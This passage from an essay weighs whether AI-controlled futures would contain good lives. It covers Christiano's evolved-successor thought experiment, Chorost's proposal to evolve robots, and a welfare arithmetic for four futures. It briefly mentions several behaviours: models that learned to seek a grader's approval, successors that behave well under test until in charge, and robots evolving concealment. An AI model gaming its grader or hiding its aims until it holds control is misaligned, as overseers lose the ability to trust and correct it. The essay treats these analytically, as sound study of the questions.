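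This future does recreate one important condition from human evolution, repeated trade between agents that remember one another's behaviour. That would give AIs reason to deal fairly, but not to help anyone with nothing to offer, such as an obsolete model, a simulated animal or a human whose work they no longer needed. Attachment would need another cause, perhaps a long partnership in which two agents had adapted so closely to each other that neither could easily be replaced.

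### Successors that people evolve on purpose

If the trouble with AI is that training doesn't resemble evolution, people could try evolving their successors instead. Christiano explored this idea in a 2018 thought experiment. He calls an AI a good successor if giving it control of the world would be better than accepting a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building AI that does what people want. If extinction has a value of zero, a good successor's future must be at least 90% as valuable as the one people would have made with an aligned AI.

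In the thought experiment, people simulate Earth, restarting the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They then show its members the real world and hand over control. The simulated civilisation runs on fast computers, so it soon overtakes its makers.

Christiano's main reason for taking this seriously is the golden rule. If every civilisation in the universe did the same, each would give up its own world and gain another inside somebody else's simulation, and none would have to gamble on extinction. The drawback is that selfish civilisations could keep their own worlds and still gain a second from kind ones. He therefore suggests testing whether each simulated civilisation would make the same offer in our position, and freeing only those that would. A critic replied that predicting the behaviour of an alien society might be about as hard as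 aligning an AI. A society that suspected a test could also behave well until it was in charge. Christiano considers the plan wildly impractical and would much prefer an aligned AI, because it would let people keep thinking before they made an irreversible choice.

As an experiment, the plan would avoid Bostrom's selection effect, because people watching the simulations from outside would see the failures too. After 1,000 runs, they could count how often intelligence appeared without love, or love without any concern for strangers. However, the process as a whole would not be indifferent, because people who cared about the result would test the evolved candidates for kindness and choose among them. A good outcome would therefore be partly due to moral concern that already existed.

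Simulating evolution would also cause suffering. If simulated people can have lives that matter, simulated gazelles can presumably die in pain. Each run could repeat hundreds of millions of years of hunger, parasites and early death. If one civilisation in ten passed the test, people would have to run about ten such histories to get one successor, and then decide what to do with the nine civilisations that failed. Christiano mentions shortcuts, such as choosing chance events that favour life, or using a smaller population for more generations. The second might not help the animals, because a tenth of the population over ten times as many generations comes to the same number of lives.

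In *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve* (Slate, 2016), the science writer Michael Chorost recommends doing something similar with robots. He argues that an AI can't want anything until it has feelings, and that feelings will evolve only in a "lethally complex" environment that destroys ineffective systems and rewards effective ones. He imagines robots with billions of tiny manipulators tending an ecosystem sealed inside a large spaceship. The successful robots build more of their kind, and people recycle the rest. Once the robots have sensations, he expects them to develop simple moral intuitions, such as returning favours and not harming kin. They would then step onto Singer's escalator of reasoning, because they would have to bargain in a human-dominated economy and would face resistance if they behaved badly.

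*When AI Journalism Goes Bad* (Conn, 2016) objected that Chorost's essay shows a poor understanding of how AI might evolve. The essay's first premise does look wrong, because the models that learned to seek a grader's approval pursued a goal persistently, and nobody has shown that they felt anything. An AI could therefore become dangerous long before it had the feelings that Chorost thinks would civilise it.

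His account of morality is better because it includes kinship, exchange and reasoning, which all helped widen human concern. But AIs would be under pressure to bargain with people only while people were the stronger party. Competition in a harsh environment can also favor concealment, as when Mitri's simple robots evolved to give away less about where they had found food.

Chorost doesn't discuss what the process would be like for the robots. Feelings would evolve because robots that responded well to danger outlasted those that didn't. From the first generation that could feel, the losers could suffer, in a place that people had designed to destroy most of them. People would need a very good reason to do this, just as a laboratory would need one to breed mice this way.

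### How much would go to good lives?

The four futures differ in which conditions they recreate:

| Future | Conditions that hold | Pleasure and pain | Attachment | Moral concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI in control | Workers may need something to guide them | Perhaps none, or more pain than pleasure | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Many AIs in competition | Rivalry, and some alliances | Present only if feeling helps agents compete | Unlikely | Weak, and costly to keep |
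| AIs that work and trade | Repeated exchange, reputation, language | Possible, but uncertain | Possible between long-term partners | Likely to favour those who can repay |
| Successors evolved on purpose | Potentially all of them | Likely, with suffering along the way | Likely in some histories | Uncertain, unless people select for it |

These entries are judgements, and they leave out quantity. Suppose a future has 100 units of resources, and each unit devoted to minds produces between −1 and +1 units of welfare, depending on how good their lives are. An indifferent AI that uses 1 unit for minds and 99 for machinery produces total welfare between −1 and +1. An agent that uses 50 units for good lives produces +50.

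On these figures, the old dispute about whether natural selection favours pleasure or pain hardly affects the comparison. The indifferent AI's future falls short of the other by 49 units if its few minds are as happy as possible, and by 51 if they are as miserable as possible. Christiano similarly told a reader that even if an AI happened to want things that turned out to be conscious, we should not expect much good experience from it, because nobody would be trying to produce any.

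The result depends on the AI devoting so little to minds. If most of its workers could feel, it might devote 60 units to them, and the total could be anywhere from −60 to +60. If their lives were moderately bad, at −0.5 per unit, the total would be −30. Soares expects a total near zero because he thinks the workers would feel nothing, but the workers that Sotala and Gloor describe could make it very negative. Someone with a suffering-focused view would give more weight to every negative figure.

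A total can also be close to zero compared with the best future and still be enormous by ordinary standards. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a trillion of them suffered, 10 trillion minds would be suffering, more than 1,000 times the number of people alive today.

The example may also understate how much pleasure or suffering an agent could produce if it tried. Carl Shulman has pointed out that a civilisation could build computers designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. If some civilisations did this and very few did the opposite, even a slight preference for pleasure could determine whether the universe contained more pleasure than suffering. The same technology would let an agent deliberately create extreme suffering, for instance to extort concessions from others who wanted to prevent it.

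Human control would not guarantee +50 either. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could survive and still achieve far less than is possible. In the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, because a single serious moral mistake could lose most of the value. For example, a rich and peaceful civilisation might mistreat its digital minds or waste most of the resources in space. Suppose the value of a future is the product of five factors, and people get each of them half right. That future would have 1/32 of the best possible value, or about +3 if the best possible total is +100, which is not far above what an indifferent AI might produce by luck.

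This makes Barnett's conclusion easier to accept, but for a discouraging reason, since both futures would be worth almost nothing compared with the best one. Christiano was somewhat more hopeful about misaligned AIs. When pressed for a number, he guessed that their own flourishing might recover a quarter of the value that people would lose by failing to align them, though he could imagine the figure being zero or above 90%. If people would otherwise have achieved +50, a quarter is +12.5. An indifferent AI that spent 1 unit on minds could not reach this, so his guess makes sense only if some misaligned AIs would want things worth wanting.

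An AI might also pursue what is good instead of what humans currently prefer. Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, considers the objection that the result might be alien to human values. It replies that human values will change greatly over long periods regardless, and that handing over control only has to turn out better than the default future, which is probably far from ideal. It also suggests a compromise, in which present human values govern the nearby region of space and distant regions go to whatever is most valuable. In the example, people could keep 1 of the 100 units and leave 99 for good lives, provided that the AI receiving the 99 cared whether those lives were good.
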